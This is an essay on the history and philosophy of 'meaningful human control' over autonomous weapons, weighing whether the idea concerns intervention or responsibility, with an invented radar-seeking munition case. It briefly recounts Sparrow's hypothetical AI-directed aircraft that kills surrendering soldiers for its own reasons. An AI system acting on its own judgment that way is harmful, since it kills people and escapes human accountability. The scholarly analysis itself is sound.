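# Is meaningful human control of autonomous weapons about control or about responsibility?

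## Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap, 2004 to 2012

Meaningful human control is a phrase from the debate about autonomous weapon systems, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Campaigners introduced the phrase in 2013 as a demand on such weapons, and they seemed to be asking for control in the ordinary sense, with someone able to intervene. The philosophers who later defined it started from the worry that nobody would be responsible when an autonomous weapon killed the wrong people. On their definition, a person can have meaningful human control over a weapon that she has no power to stop. Critics say this changes the topic. The philosophers reply that control matters in this debate because of responsibility, so it should be defined in terms of responsibility. Two papers from 2004 and 2007 connected the two ideas before anyone used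 the phrase, and which side is right depends partly on how they did so.

### Autonomous weapons and an invented case

The substance of this definition comes from the US Department of Defense and the International Committee of the Red Cross. Wood (2026) uses the same definition and stresses that it covers both mechanical and computerised weapons, with or without artificial intelligence, whether they are used against people or equipment. A weapon does not have to learn or behave unpredictably to count as autonomous under it.

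Militaries classify such systems by the role they leave for a person. With a human in the loop, a person takes part in each targeting decision. With a human on the loop, the system attacks without needing human input, but a person can override it throughout. With a human off the loop, nobody can guide or stop the system after launch.

In an invented case, a commander launches a loitering munition, a small unmanned aircraft that circles with its warhead until its sensor finds a target and then dives into it. This one homes in on radar signals, and the commander sets it to search an area of 10 km by 10 km for 40 minutes. Some time after the launch, a civilian air-traffic radar in the area starts transmitting, and the munition destroys it. In version A, the munition is off the loop, meaning that nobody can recall it once it is in the air. In version B, a human operator is on the loop and has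 eight seconds to veto each strike, but his screen shows him only a target symbol, and he lets the strike go ahead. The case does not specify how carefully the commander looked for civilian radars beforehand, and many verdicts will depend on that.

### Senses and conditions of responsibility

The question of who is responsible for the loss of the radar combines at least four questions. The first is whether anybody is blameworthy, so that resentment or censure would be fitting. The second is who is accountable, meaning who has to answer for what happened and explain what she intended and believed. The third is who is legally liable, meaning whom a court may punish or order to pay. The fourth is who has a forward-looking duty to make sure such things do not happen. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, count designers,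 software developers, engineers and regulators among those who could have this forward-looking duty.

Any of these can easily exist without the others. The commander may have to explain fully to a board of inquiry why she chose that area and those 40 minutes, and her explanation may be good enough that nobody blames her. Her state may still owe compensation. The manufacturer's engineers may have a duty to improve how the munition distinguishes civilian radars from military ones, whoever was at fault this time.

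The standard view in philosophy, which Veluwenkamp and colleagues describe as orthodoxy, sets two requirements for blame. The agent must have had sufficient control over the action (the control condition) and must have been adequately aware of its consequences (the epistemic condition). In version A, the commander had full control over whether to launch and none over what happened afterwards. She could not have known that this particular radar would start transmitting, though she may well have known that civilian radars operate in such places. The operator in version B has physical control because he can stop the strike, but he has little chance of knowing what he would be stopping.

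### Matthias on machines that learn

The term "responsibility gap" goes back to Andreas Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004). Matthias, who worked at the computing centre of the University of Kassel, was not writing about weapons and mentions the targeting systems of military missiles only once, in a list. He begins with ordinary practice, in which we hold the manufacturer responsible if a machine does not work as specified, and the operator responsible if it does. The operating manual tells the operator what the machine will do, so she can use it according to her own decisions. Matthias describes this as a transfer of control from manufacturer to operator. He gives the example of a candle, which has an unwritten manual. Someone who burns down his house while using a candle properly is responsible, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

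His argument against this background runs roughly as follows.

1. We can justly hold a person responsible for an outcome only if she had control over it, and control requires that she knew the relevant facts and could choose between alternatives in the light of them.
2. A machine that goes on learning in use alters the rules by which it operates, so that neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do.
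3. Human supervision cannot make good the loss where the machine has better information than its supervisor, or works too fast for one.
4. For a growing class of machine actions, therefore, nobody has enough control to take on the responsibility.
5. Society must either give up such machines or face a responsibility gap, that is, outcomes for which it can justly hold nobody responsible.

Matthias thinks giving up learning machines is unrealistic, since tasks such as traffic control and planetary exploration are too complex for simple programs that people can verify.

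Most of the paper defends the second premise by describing how the programmer's job has changed. Someone who writes a conventional program enters it statement by statement, so she can inspect and correct it, and any error is hers. A neural network stores its information in a large matrix of numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so people can only test it from outside. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error in the place where it works, also removes the distinction between training and use. The system has to make some errors to improve, so errors are part of the method. In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the program, and the programmer does not write the code. A mobile or networked system may also operate where its maker cannot observe it, so she may hear of a fault only long afterwards.

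One of Matthias's examples is an adaptive lift that has learned the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses a meeting, which causes a large financial loss. Even if the manufacturer can prove that waiting times will approach an optimum in the long run, it could not have predicted or prevented this wait. Matthias concludes that we therefore cannot justly hold the manufacturer responsible for it.

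If Matthias's argument succeeds, it establishes a gap only in responsibility for the particular outcome. Someone can still be responsible for the decision to put the machine into service. In a footnote Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling lifts of this type if it did not advertise the dangers properly. In another he dismisses statistical knowledge, on the grounds that knowing 97 per cent of lifts run within one per cent of their best performance is no guarantee against errors and so does not help settle who is responsible. But a person who knows a failure rate knows something about the risk, and people are ordinarily held responsible for the known risks they take. Much of the later dispute concerns how much responsibility for the decision to use the machine covers.

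### Sparrow on robots and war crimes

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applied the question of responsibility to weapons at a time when the US Army planned to have a largely robotic force, the Future Combat Systems project, ready by 2012. In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) imagines an unmanned aircraft, directed by a sophisticated artificial intelligence, that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their arms and clearly want to surrender. He stipulates that there was no targeting error and no confusion in the orders. The machine had reasons for the attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources, but none that could justify it. A human who did the same would be charged with war crimes, so Sparrow asks whom we should try when a machine does it.

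1. To fight a war justly, it must be possible to hold someone justly responsible for the deaths in it, and for civilian deaths in particular.
2. When a sufficiently autonomous weapon kills wrongly, we cannot justly hold its programmers responsible, unless they were negligent.
3. We cannot justly hold the commander who ordered its use responsible.
4. We cannot hold the machine responsible.
5. There is nobody else.
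6. It is therefore unethical to use such weapons in war.

(The fifth step is unstated in the paper, but the argument needs it.)

Sparrow gives several grounds for the opening premise. Respect for an enemy requires at the very least that someone accept responsibility for the decision to kill him. His relatives have a claim to know who is responsible for his death and why he died. The rule that combatants must distinguish legitimate from illegitimate targets makes sense only if there are people to whom it applies. And if nobody could identify the perpetrators of war crimes, there would be no prosecutions, with disastrous effects on how people fight. Sparrow accepts that some deaths in war are accidents for which nobody is to blame. But he objects to weapons whose nature makes it typically impossible to hold anyone responsible, and he thinks this is part of what is wrong with anti-personnel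 mines.

These grounds do not all call for the same sort of responsibility. The relatives want accountability, and a commander who can explain why she launched the weapon partly provides it, whether or not she deserves blame. Prosecution requires legal liability. Sparrow says only that he means moral and legal responsibility rather than merely causal responsibility, and he examines the candidates in terms of blame and punishment.

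There are two reasons not to hold the programmers responsible. First, they may have told the buyer that the system sometimes attacks the wrong targets, in which case whoever sends it into battle anyway takes on the responsibility. Second, and more importantly, a system that learns from experience may make decisions that its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged, and this possibility is part of what "autonomous" means. Blaming the programmers for those decisions would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

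That seems to leave the commander, who accepted the risk when she gave the order. Sparrow excludes her because her orders influence the weapon's actions but do not determine them, and their influence shrinks as the weapon becomes more autonomous. If the machine really chooses its own targets, at some point it becomes unfair to hold her responsible for the deaths.

Sparrow argues that the machine cannot be held responsible because it cannot be punished. To be morally responsible is to be a fitting object of blame or praise, and so of punishment or reward. Punishment requires that the offender can suffer, and in a way that others find morally compelling. If we later discovered that the machine was innocent, we would have to feel that we had seriously wronged it. No machine then in existence or being designed came close to meeting this condition. A machine that did would be a moral person, whose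 destruction we ought to mourn like a soldier's death, and it would no longer serve the purpose of fighting wars without risking soldiers.

Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control but not autonomous enough to bear responsibility for what they do. He expects advanced weapons to be in the same position for the foreseeable future. He argues that holding the commander responsible anyway would be unfair to her, but that not doing so would be unfair to the people the weapon may kill.

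The argument's strength depends on premises 3 and 5 and on how much autonomy the weapon has. Sparrow thought the weapons of his day were still like other long-range weapons that may go astray, and he did not claim that they already opened a responsibility gap. His survey of them includes the US Air Force's planned Low Cost Autonomous Attack System, which was similar to the munition in the radar case. It was to search an area of 33 square miles (about 85 square kilometres) for targets such as surface-to-air missile systems and attack what it identified.

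### The control that both arguments assume

Neither author defines control by its use in weapons law or engineering, but later writers have a name for what they take both of them to mean. Veluwenkamp and colleagues call it operational control: a person has it over a system as long as she is physically capable of intervening in the system's operation. Veluwenkamp and van den Hoven (2023), in *Design for values and conceptual engineering*, write Sparrow's version as a pair of inferences, where the arrow means that anyone who asserts what stands on the left ought to accept what stands on the right:

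A is responsible for outcome O → A controls O

A controls O → A can, or could, causally influence O

One argument holds that humans cannot have direct causal interaction with a fully autonomous weapon, so they do not control it and, without control, are not responsible for what it does.

The texts mostly support this reading. Matthias's clearest example is a Mars vehicle that does not learn and is controlled remotely from Earth. It falls into a hole during a sandstorm, while radio signals take 20 minutes to arrive. Neither the technician nor anybody else is responsible, according to Matthias, because the technician had too little control over the vehicle. Visibility was poor, and the signal delay stopped him from acting in time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* likewise says that the gap grows as people become less able to control a technology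 directly or to intervene in it. A note in Matthias's paper complicates this reading, because he says there that his notion of control was inspired by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. For them, control means acting from a mechanism that is one's own and responds to reasons, which does not require a power to intervene. But Matthias makes little use of their notion, and his argument is about whether people can predict a machine and correct it.

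The formula is too weak to capture what Sparrow means by control. In version A of the radar case, the commander could influence the outcome, since there would have been no strike without her order. If causal influence were enough, she would be in control and there would be no responsibility gap. Sparrow grants that orders influence an autonomous weapon but denies that this is control. He does not think reliability is enough either. He remarks that a child assassin might be a surer way of killing a particular enemy than a bomb dropped from a great height, yet those who send the child do not control what the child does. He needs a more demanding account, on which either the person's decision determines what the weapon attacks or she can intervene while it operates.

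In ordinary usage, control does not always require the ability to intervene. Veluwenkamp and colleagues point to mining and demolition, where people speak of controlled explosions although nobody can intervene in one after it has begun. The engineers seem to have control because they have set things up to produce a certain result. If that counts as control, then the inability to recall a munition does not by itself show that it is out of control, and the step from "nobody could intervene" to "nobody is responsible" needs a further argument.

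### Commanders already answer for what they cannot steer

The most common objection to Sparrow was that military practice had long since dealt with his problem, because armies already hold officers responsible for things they cannot directly control, such as a shell already fired or a private's trigger finger. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, points to the chain of command, which distributes responsibility among decision makers at different levels and limits the autonomy of those below. Jenks and Roff (2022), in *AI Enabled Weapons*, describe a legal model, command responsibility, which makes commanders criminally liable for foreseeable violations by their subordinates even when the commanders did not share the guilty state of mind. Champagne and Tonkens (2013), in *Bridging the Responsibility Gap in Automated Warfare*, agree with Sparrow that someone must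 be responsible for everything done in a war, and suggest that a person of sufficiently high standing could accept the responsibility in advance, as a kind of "blank check".

Sparrow's 2007 paper already contained part of his answer. He accepts the comparison with artillery for any weapon that is autonomous only in the sense that it is unpredictable. The officer who orders the use of such a weapon accepts that it may hit something other than its target, and she remains responsible. But he finds this an odd way to think of a "smart" weapon. Its makers advertise it as more reliable than a shell, so its autonomy consists in the capacity to choose targets, which a shell lacks, rather than in a tendency to stray.

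The comparison with child soldiers also answers the argument about subordinates. When an adult soldier commits a crime, he is responsible, and the law may hold his commander responsible too. If the one who did the killing cannot bear responsibility, the commander has to take the blame in his place, which is different from sharing the guilt of a soldier who can. The same reply applies to the blank check, whose signer becomes liable, and perhaps accountable, but not blameworthy for an act she had no control over. The proposal works if we need somebody to pay and explain. It is more doubtful whether it also gives the enemy's relatives what Sparrow thinks we owe them.

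Sparrow's answer to the artillery comparison is the weaker of the two, because it depends on the claim that a machine really chooses. In 2007 he left this open, and admitted that the sense in which an autonomous weapon "could" attack a target other than the intended one must remain somewhat mysterious. Wood argues that present and near-future systems execute processes and do not make decisions in any meaningful sense. Several replies had appeared in the meantime, including Hellström's *On the moral responsibility of military robots* (2012), which compared how responsibility falls in imagined war scenarios with and without robots, and Lokhorst and van den Hoven's *Responsibility for military robots* (2012). Van den Hoven later helped to write the best-known definition of meaningful human control.

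In *Robots and respect*, Sparrow (2016) listed both among the works that had made his argument controversial, and made a partial concession. He suspected that the argument depended on a richer notion of autonomy than the one he was now using. Under his newer definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can identify and choose targets without human oversight and is complex enough that, even when it functions perfectly, some uncertainty remains about what it will attack and why. He thought that at least some of the weapons then in development would probably have no agency, and that they arguably only transmitted the intentions of those who commanded their use.

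The munition in the radar case seems to be a weapon of this sort, since it does not learn and nothing it does resembles a choice. So on Sparrow's own later view, the commander in version A is probably in the position of the artillery officer. The cases differ in that a shell that lands on a school has missed, whereas this munition hit exactly the kind of thing it homes on, but it is hard to see how that difference could produce a responsibility gap. If the commander never checked for civilian radars, she was careless, and we can blame her for the launch and for a loss she should have foreseen. If she checked thoroughly and had every reason to think there were none, perhaps nobody is to blame. But the same is true of a careful gunner whose shell kills someone he had no way of knowing about, and people call that an accident of war. Sparrow's conclusion follows only if such accidents are typical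 of the weapon, which depends on how large an area commanders search, for how long, and what else is transmitting there.

Some still argue that responsibility has not really shifted. Filler (2026), in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare*, holds that it stays with the people who decide when and how to use force. He adds that a commander does not avoid moral responsibility by refusing a more precise, AI-enabled weapon and accepting avoidable civilian harm instead.

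### Whether a human veto closes the gap

The obvious remedy for the lack of a human decision is to require one. When Sparrow asked the manager of the Future Combat Systems project about this, the officer quickly insisted that a human operator would approve any decision to open fire. Sparrow accepted that such a rule would avoid his dilemma in the short to medium term, but he did not expect it to last. Some kinds of combat, especially in the air, would eventually require decisions faster than a human can make them. The radio link between weapon and operator is also an early target for any enemy, and once one state has weapons that work without it, others have a strong incentive to follow.

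Matthias had considered the same proposal for a civilian system, a program that diagnoses lung cancer from microscope images. A human expert could check every diagnosis, but the makers had developed the program for places where no expert is available, and nobody would need it if there were enough experts.

A further problem arises even when a human makes the final decision. Sparrow describes research on cockpit displays in which a computer interprets the radar data and shows the pilot moving icons, marked as friend or foe. The pilot decides whether to fire, but he relies on an identification that he did not make and has no time to check. Sparrow asks, without answering, whether we can hold him responsible if the icon was wrong. The operator in version B is in the same situation. He could have stopped the strike, yet few people would be comfortable blaming him for the radar error. Under the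 operational definition, he had control but lacked knowledge of the facts. Matthias's official definition makes that knowledge part of control, so under it he never had control.

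## What campaigners and governments first meant by the phrase, 2012 to 2017

Whether philosophers changed the topic, as they are charged with doing, depends partly on what the people who introduced "meaningful human control" wanted. If they wanted someone to be able to steer or stop a weapon, then a definition that drops this requirement does change the topic. But the philosophers only developed the original idea if the aim was for someone to answer for what the weapon did. Most of the early texts list their requirements, so we can check which concern intervention and which concern accountability. Many concern neither, and deal with what a person has to know and when she has to decide.

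### The American directive of 2012

The US Department of Defense issued its policy, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, on 21 November 2012, before anyone had used the phrase "meaningful human control". Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes it as the first policy that any country had announced on fully autonomous weapons. The policy's central clause requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise this judgment when she decides to launch, even if she cannot intervene afterwards. The policy uses the word "control" mainly where the Department worries about losing control of a system, for instance to unauthorised parties.

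Two clauses deal with stopping. The first requires a weapon to complete its engagements within a time that fits what the commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must break off or request further human input, so the machine does the stopping. The second comes closer to operational control because it requires clear procedures for trained operators to activate and deactivate system functions, but it does not require that they be able to deactivate a munition already in flight.

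The Department did treat supervised weapons more leniently. Its forces could use them to defend bases and crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous, provided the weapons did not select humans as targets. A munition like the one in version A of the radar case, which nobody can recall, would presumably have needed approval from three senior officials before development and again before fielding. So the lack of a human supervisor made approval harder to get but did not rule the weapon out.

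None of the directive's policy clauses specifies who is accountable when a weapon hits the wrong target. The directive requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to do so with appropriate care and in accordance with the law of war. That gives a court or board of inquiry a standard to judge them by, but it does not guarantee that anyone will be accountable for the outcome. A whole enclosure, titled "Responsibilities", assigns particular offices the forward-looking duties of testing, training and legal review. The Department of Defense kept the clause on human judgment when it amended the directive in May 2017.

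### Article 36 and control over individual attacks

The phrase comes from Article 36, a British organisation that works on weapons law, which first used it in response to a government promise. In March 2013 Lord Astor, a defence minister, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapon systems would always be under human control. But in its 2011 doctrine, his ministry had described an unmanned aircraft that searches an area for a type of target, and called it only a small technical step to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The ministry said this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of the law of war.

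In Article 36's *Killer Robots: UK Government Policy on Fully Autonomous Weapons* (2013), which appeared in April on the day the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots was launched in London, the organisation asked the government what its promise amounted to. Some human always sets certain parameters of a mission, even for a fully autonomous weapon, and Article 36 thought this was clearly not enough. It listed three requirements, and added that there might be others:

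- Information: the operator and those who plan the attack need to know enough about the target area, the aims of the mission, the weapon's effects there, and why any specific object has been suggested as a target.
- Action: a human operator must start the attack by a positive action.
- Accountability: those who assess the information and carry out the attack need to be accountable for its outcomes.

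Control also had to apply to individual attacks. One attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 said that control stops being meaningful if a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each need timely consideration of the target, the context and the likely effects.

Nothing in this list gives anyone the power to stop a weapon after launch, since the action requirement is about starting an attack. Version A of the radar case probably still fails the test. The commander launches the munition by a positive action, and her superiors can hold her to account for the result, but at launch there is no specific object for her to have information about, only a type of signal. The operator in version B can stop the strike, but that does not help meet the 2013 requirements, and he also lacks the required information because he sees only a target symbol.

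Article 36 listed accountability as a condition of meaningful control. This is odd because Matthias and Sparrow treat control as a condition of responsibility, so that we find out whether a commander had control in order to decide whether we can hold her responsible. On Article 36's list, we have to establish that she is accountable before we can say that she had meaningful control. It would then be circular to use her control to show that she is accountable, as the later philosophers need to do.

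The organisation's main reason for wanting control also differed from Sparrow's. The ministry had written that the rules of distinction and proportionality would be difficult for a machine to solve. Article 36 objected to the idea that they have a solution. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to the military advantage, and nobody can state where the tipping point lies, so a person has to make a moral judgment. In its view, the law has force because people who could break it repeatedly choose to comply, and nobody would want to deploy a machine that was free to choose otherwise. This argument is about who should make the decision, and it would still apply if there were always someone to blame afterwards.

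By November 2013 the organisation Article 36 was addressing the member states of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the UN treaty under which governments discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. Its *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013) opens its discussion of the phrase by calling control over weapons fundamental, along with "concomitant responsibility and accountability for consequences". The word "concomitant" suggests that responsibility accompanies control, not that control exists for the sake of responsibility.

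The same memorandum discusses weapons that nobody can steer after launch. A commander who fires a sensor-fused weapon chooses the area it will search but has no further control over which object it hits. The weapon strikes the first object that matches its target settings, which might specify the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and Article 36 pointed out that a school bus might match them too. The organisation wrote that people still control such weapons through the target settings and through limits on the area and time of operation. If both limits are tight, the commander can be expected to know what else is in the area, and so to assess the risk to civilians and, if necessary, suspend or cancel the attack. This is the first mention in these papers of stopping an attack, which good information allows a commander to do. If she cannot influence the weapon after launch, she has to do it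 beforehand.

In an updated version for the May 2014 meeting, Article 36 (2014) added the case of Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can search for targets by itself. In Afghanistan the rules of engagement required a human to monitor each engagement until impact, and the military introduced additional mechanisms for this. So soldiers themselves sometimes insisted on such supervision, though because of the kind of war they were fighting there.

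### Campaigners who wanted a power to abort

Other members of the campaign used the phrase more simply. Human Rights Watch (2013) told the states in Geneva that there should always be meaningful human control "over targeting and kill decisions", because it would be inherently wrong for robots to make them. *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (Human Rights Watch, 2016) explained the term as control over selecting and engaging targets. Both use the phrase to refer to who decides, and neither makes blame part of its meaning.

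The strictest version came from the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, whose members included staff of Article 36. *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* (Horowitz and Scharre 2015) reproduces the minimum standards that the committee presented in May 2014. Under these standards, a commander must be fully aware of the situation in the target area and able to react to any change since the attack was planned. She must think actively about the attack, with enough time to deliberate on the target and the likely harm. There must also be a way to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

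These three standards require operational control, and none mentions accountability. They are the best historical evidence for the critics because they show that some campaigners did mean what the critics take the phrase to mean. The munition in version A is unacceptable under these standards because nobody can call it back. Version B can be aborted, but it does not meet the standards for awareness and time to deliberate.

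Horowitz and Scharre, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, thought the standards described a kind of control that has rarely existed in war. Nobody can call back a thrown rock, and commanders have lacked perfect knowledge of the target area since at least the catapult. We cannot use a definition that excludes most weapons in history to identify what is new about autonomous ones. This is a good objection to the abort requirement as a minimum for all weapons, but a weaker one to applying that requirement only to weapons that search for a long time. The situation can change much more while a munition circles for 40 minutes than while a rock is in the air.

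### Accountability as a purpose

Horowitz and Scharre also asked what the phrase was for, which was unclear from the campaigners' lists. They found three concerns in the debate: accountability, moral responsibility and controllability. They called accountability "chief among the motivations". The feared gap in accountability arises when a weapon that normally complies with the laws of war fails and strikes the wrong target. People developed, tested, built and deployed the weapon, but the person in charge did not choose that target, so nobody may be responsible for the error. In a note they give a real example from the Iraq war of 2003, when the American Patriot air-defence system mistakenly attacked two friendly aircraft and killed the pilots.

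Horowitz and Scharre trace the gap to a malfunction, which makes it somewhat different from Sparrow's problem, which arose from the machine's own choice. Armies have long experience of weapons that malfunction.

Horowitz and Scharre's own definition has three components: operators make informed, conscious decisions about using the weapon; they have enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to ensure that they act lawfully; and design, testing and training give them effective control over the weapon's use. Horowitz and Scharre hold that people have effective control even over missiles they cannot recall, as long as trained operators understand how the weapon will behave and what its limits are, so the last component is not a demand for operational control. They reject any general requirement that operators be able to abort or retarget a weapon after launch, because they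 think it is infeasible and has no precedent.

Horowitz and Scharre leave accountability out of the components of meaningful human control because they treat it as a result of them. When people make informed decisions and know enough to judge whether their actions are lawful, they are responsible for those actions and "therefore accountable". This is the closest any early text comes to the philosophers' later position. On this view, control consists of whatever enables a person to be responsible, and does not include a power to intervene.

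But the definition does not obviously close the accountability gap that motivates it. Suppose a commander makes an informed decision to use a well-tested weapon lawfully, and it malfunctions. She is accountable for deciding to use it, but the definition doesn't settle whether she is also accountable for the strike that went wrong, which is the question the gap raised. Article 36 had asked for accountability for the outcomes of an attack. That covers this case, but it only states a requirement and doesn't explain how to meet it. Horowitz and Scharre concede that more work is needed to determine how to ensure accountability in different scenarios.

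There is also some reason to doubt that accountability was the campaigners' chief motive. In discussing motives, Horowitz and Scharre cite the April 2013 paper for the view that humans ought to make the moral judgments involved in an attack, whether or not machines could make them lawfully. Their own view is that the concept should fundamentally help to ensure that people use weapons in accordance with international law. They also treat controllability as a separate concern. They worry about a weapon that is lawful when it works but may attack many wrong targets when it fails, and an army would have that problem even if it knew exactly whom to hold responsible.

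### Before, during and after an attack

Richard Moyes, the head of Article 36, developed the idea further with Heather Roff, a political scientist then at Oxford and Arizona State University. Roff and Moyes (2016), in *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, start from the premises that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force without any human control, and that a human who simply presses a "fire" button when a computer prompts him does not have substantive control. They derive four elements: predictable, reliable and transparent technology; accurate information for the user; timely human action with a potential for timely intervention; and accountability to a certain standard.

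Roff and Moyes then spread control over three stages. Before a war, it depends on how people design and acquire weapons and train soldiers to use them. During the war, a commander weighs what she expects from a weapon in a particular place against the risk of unwanted effects. Afterwards, institutions establish who has to answer for what happened. Roff and Moyes require control at the tactical level, so a general doesn't control the attacks in a campaign just by approving the campaign. A weapon may go from one attack to another only if a human orders it to and makes a legal judgment about each attack.

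The power to intervene is now an explicit element, but a weak one. Roff and Moyes allow the intervention to come from another system or a process instead of a human, and "timely" can mean anything from picoseconds to days. Moyes is more definite in a background paper for the same meeting, published by Article 36 (2016). He points out that Article 57 of the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions calls for a capacity to cancel or suspend an attack. He also argues that in environments of equal complexity, a larger area and a longer time always mean less control, because people and vehicles move around and the commander's intentions may change. A weapon that operates over a longer period may therefore need some means of being stopped. On this view, the power to stop a weapon makes up for a long search, so the munition in the radar case may need it even though a shell that finds its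 target within seconds does not.

In the joint paper, accountability is one of the elements of control. It also influences people beforehand, because a commander who knows that she will face consequences has a reason to be careful. Roff and Moyes expect accountability to become more straightforward once states accept the requirement of control, since it will then be established that those who exert control are responsible. They point out that command responsibility, too, requires a commander to have had effective control over her subordinates. Here responsibility depends on control, as it does for Sparrow.

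Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Modern War Institute, later objected to including accountability on the list. She argues that meaningful control must have some effect on what the system does, whereas responsibility is important but separate, because it becomes relevant only after an attack. The point about consequences partly answers her, since the commander in the radar case is more likely to check for civilian radars before she launches if she expects an inquiry. But accountability is then useful because it improves control, while the philosophers' reply to their critics requires that control matter because of responsibility.

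### Whether the phrase was too vague to have a meaning

People complained early on that nobody had defined "meaningful human control". Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a clear definition it could become a "pleasant-sounding catchphrase" that only shifts the debate to the meaning of "meaningful". Worse, they said, it might seem to solve the problems of autonomy without doing so, and lead governments to bad policy. They found that people disagreed even about its legal role. Some saw it as a way to ensure compliance with existing law, while others wanted a new rule that could forbid weapons even when their use would comply with existing law.

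Article 36 answered that it had deliberately left the phrase open. It had always offered the phrase as a way to structure debate, and in 2013 it had asked states to consider how they would define it. Moyes added in 2016 that "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would be just as vague until someone specified the necessary form of control. He suspected that some of the criticism came from diplomats who disliked a formula that states had not initiated.

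The phrase worked as diplomacy. Amoroso and Tamburrini (2019), in *Filling the Empty Box*, observe that a number of states took an immediate interest in it, though they had not done so with the call for a ban. Governments could support the phrase without agreeing on which weapons it excluded. The campaigners still wanted a ban, however. Article 36's *Remarks to the CCW on autonomous weapons systems, 13 May 2014* (2014) proposed a treaty with a positive obligation of control, which would also prohibit any weapon without it.

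The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof took a middle position in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"* (2016). She saw benefits in an imprecise standard when states have to agree on how to regulate a new technology, but she wanted a lower limit on how they may interpret it. Every attack must still meet the existing requirements of distinction, proportionality and feasible precautions, and no interpretation of the phrase should conflict with them. For example, a state could not prefer a weapon under closer human control if that choice weakened the protection civilians already have. Her limit comes from the law on targeting and leaves open whether control requires a power to intervene.

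The vagueness helps the philosophers somewhat, because a later definition could not contradict the phrase if it had no settled content in 2016. But Moyes said the word "meaningful" showed that the form or nature of the necessary control needed further definition. He was inviting states to decide which kind of human control is enough. A condition that is not a kind of control does not answer that question, so the critics can still ask whether the philosophers' conditions are kinds of control.

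### Roff's account of what she and Moyes meant

Eight years after the joint paper, Roff complained in *Magnifying human confusion* (2024) that academics, politicians and campaigners had all misunderstood the phrase. She writes that the control consists of processes and rules that people create to manage the conduct of war. The phrase was never an argument for direct physical control over weapons, she writes, and Moyes's earliest version did not entail such control either. Nobody has ever had absolute physical control over a weapon after releasing it, whether from a sling or a nuclear silo. She also reports that Moyes privately called the phrase a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table.

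Her testimony is useful evidence, though she is defending her own work and joined Moyes only in 2014, after he had coined the phrase. The 2013 wording supports her on the main point. Article 36 did not ask for a power to steer or stop a weapon in flight, and its November memorandum describes weapons that people control only by setting limits in advance. Her claim that the debate never contained a requirement of absolute physical control is less well supported. It is true if "absolute" is read strictly, but the May 2014 standards required a means of aborting any attack, and she and Moyes themselves included a potential for timely intervention.

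The clause on individual attacks also requires more than general processes and rules, because it limits what a weapon may do before a human has to decide again. An army could have excellent procedures for design, training and investigation and still violate the clause by sending out a machine that goes from one attack to the next for a week. Roff recognises that Moyes meant the clause to constrain weapons in time and space. But this constraint requires the weapon to stop and wait for a person, which is a form of control over its operation, even if nobody can call back a particular missile.

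Another of her claims, that "meaningful human control" and the American "appropriate human judgment" are essentially the same, is hard to accept for the same reason. She is right that under both, the obligations of the law of war fall on people and not on weapons. But Article 36 had asked for a fresh human decision for each attack and for someone to be accountable for the outcome, and the 2012 directive requires neither.

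### How far accountability was there from the start

Accountability was part of the phrase's first definition, in April 2013, but a power to intervene was not. Among these texts, only the standards of May 2014 make that power a condition for every attack, so critics are wrong to assume that everyone originally meant operational control. In 2018, philosophers defined meaningful human control by whether a system responds to human reasons, and whether some human understands the system and her own responsibility for it. Responsibility was already part of the debate by then, and there was no agreed demand for a power to intervene that they could have abandoned.

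But accountability was only one element among several, and the others were usually not there to serve it. Article 36 wanted people to know what they were attacking and to decide on each attack, mainly because it thought the law requires human moral judgment. Human Rights Watch thought it was wrong for machines to make life-and-death decisions. Both demands would remain even if someone were accountable for every strike. Only Horowitz and Scharre made accountability a leading purpose of control, and even they kept controllability as another. The history therefore supports the claim that control and responsibility were linked from the beginning, but not the stronger claim that people wanted control for the sake of responsibility. The philosophers have to defend that stronger claim by argument.

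## Control without the power to intervene, 2018 to 2021

By 2017 several lists set out what meaningful human control should include, but no theory explained why. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, offered what they thought was the first full philosophical account, which they wanted engineers to be able to turn into design requirements. They cite Article 36 for the principle that humans should remain in control of decisions about lethal force and "thus morally responsible for" them. They therefore looked for a kind of control from which responsibility follows, and found one in the philosophy of free will. Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, proposed a different definition. Neither account requires the power to stop the weapon, and the charge of changing the topic is aimed at accounts like these.

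### Guidance control

Philosophers disagree about whether people control their everyday actions, and so are responsible for them, if those actions are caused by their genes, brains and upbringing. Incompatibilists think that such causes rule out responsibility. Some of them, the libertarians, believe that humans have a special power to escape these causes, while the sceptics conclude that nobody is ever responsible for anything. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for actions with ordinary causes, provided the causes are of the right kind. Hobbes and Hume thought people were responsible for an action if it came from their own desires and not from outside force. This test is too broad, because the actions of someone with a serious mental disorder may also come from their own desires. Later compatibilists therefore ask whether the person could govern their action by reasons.

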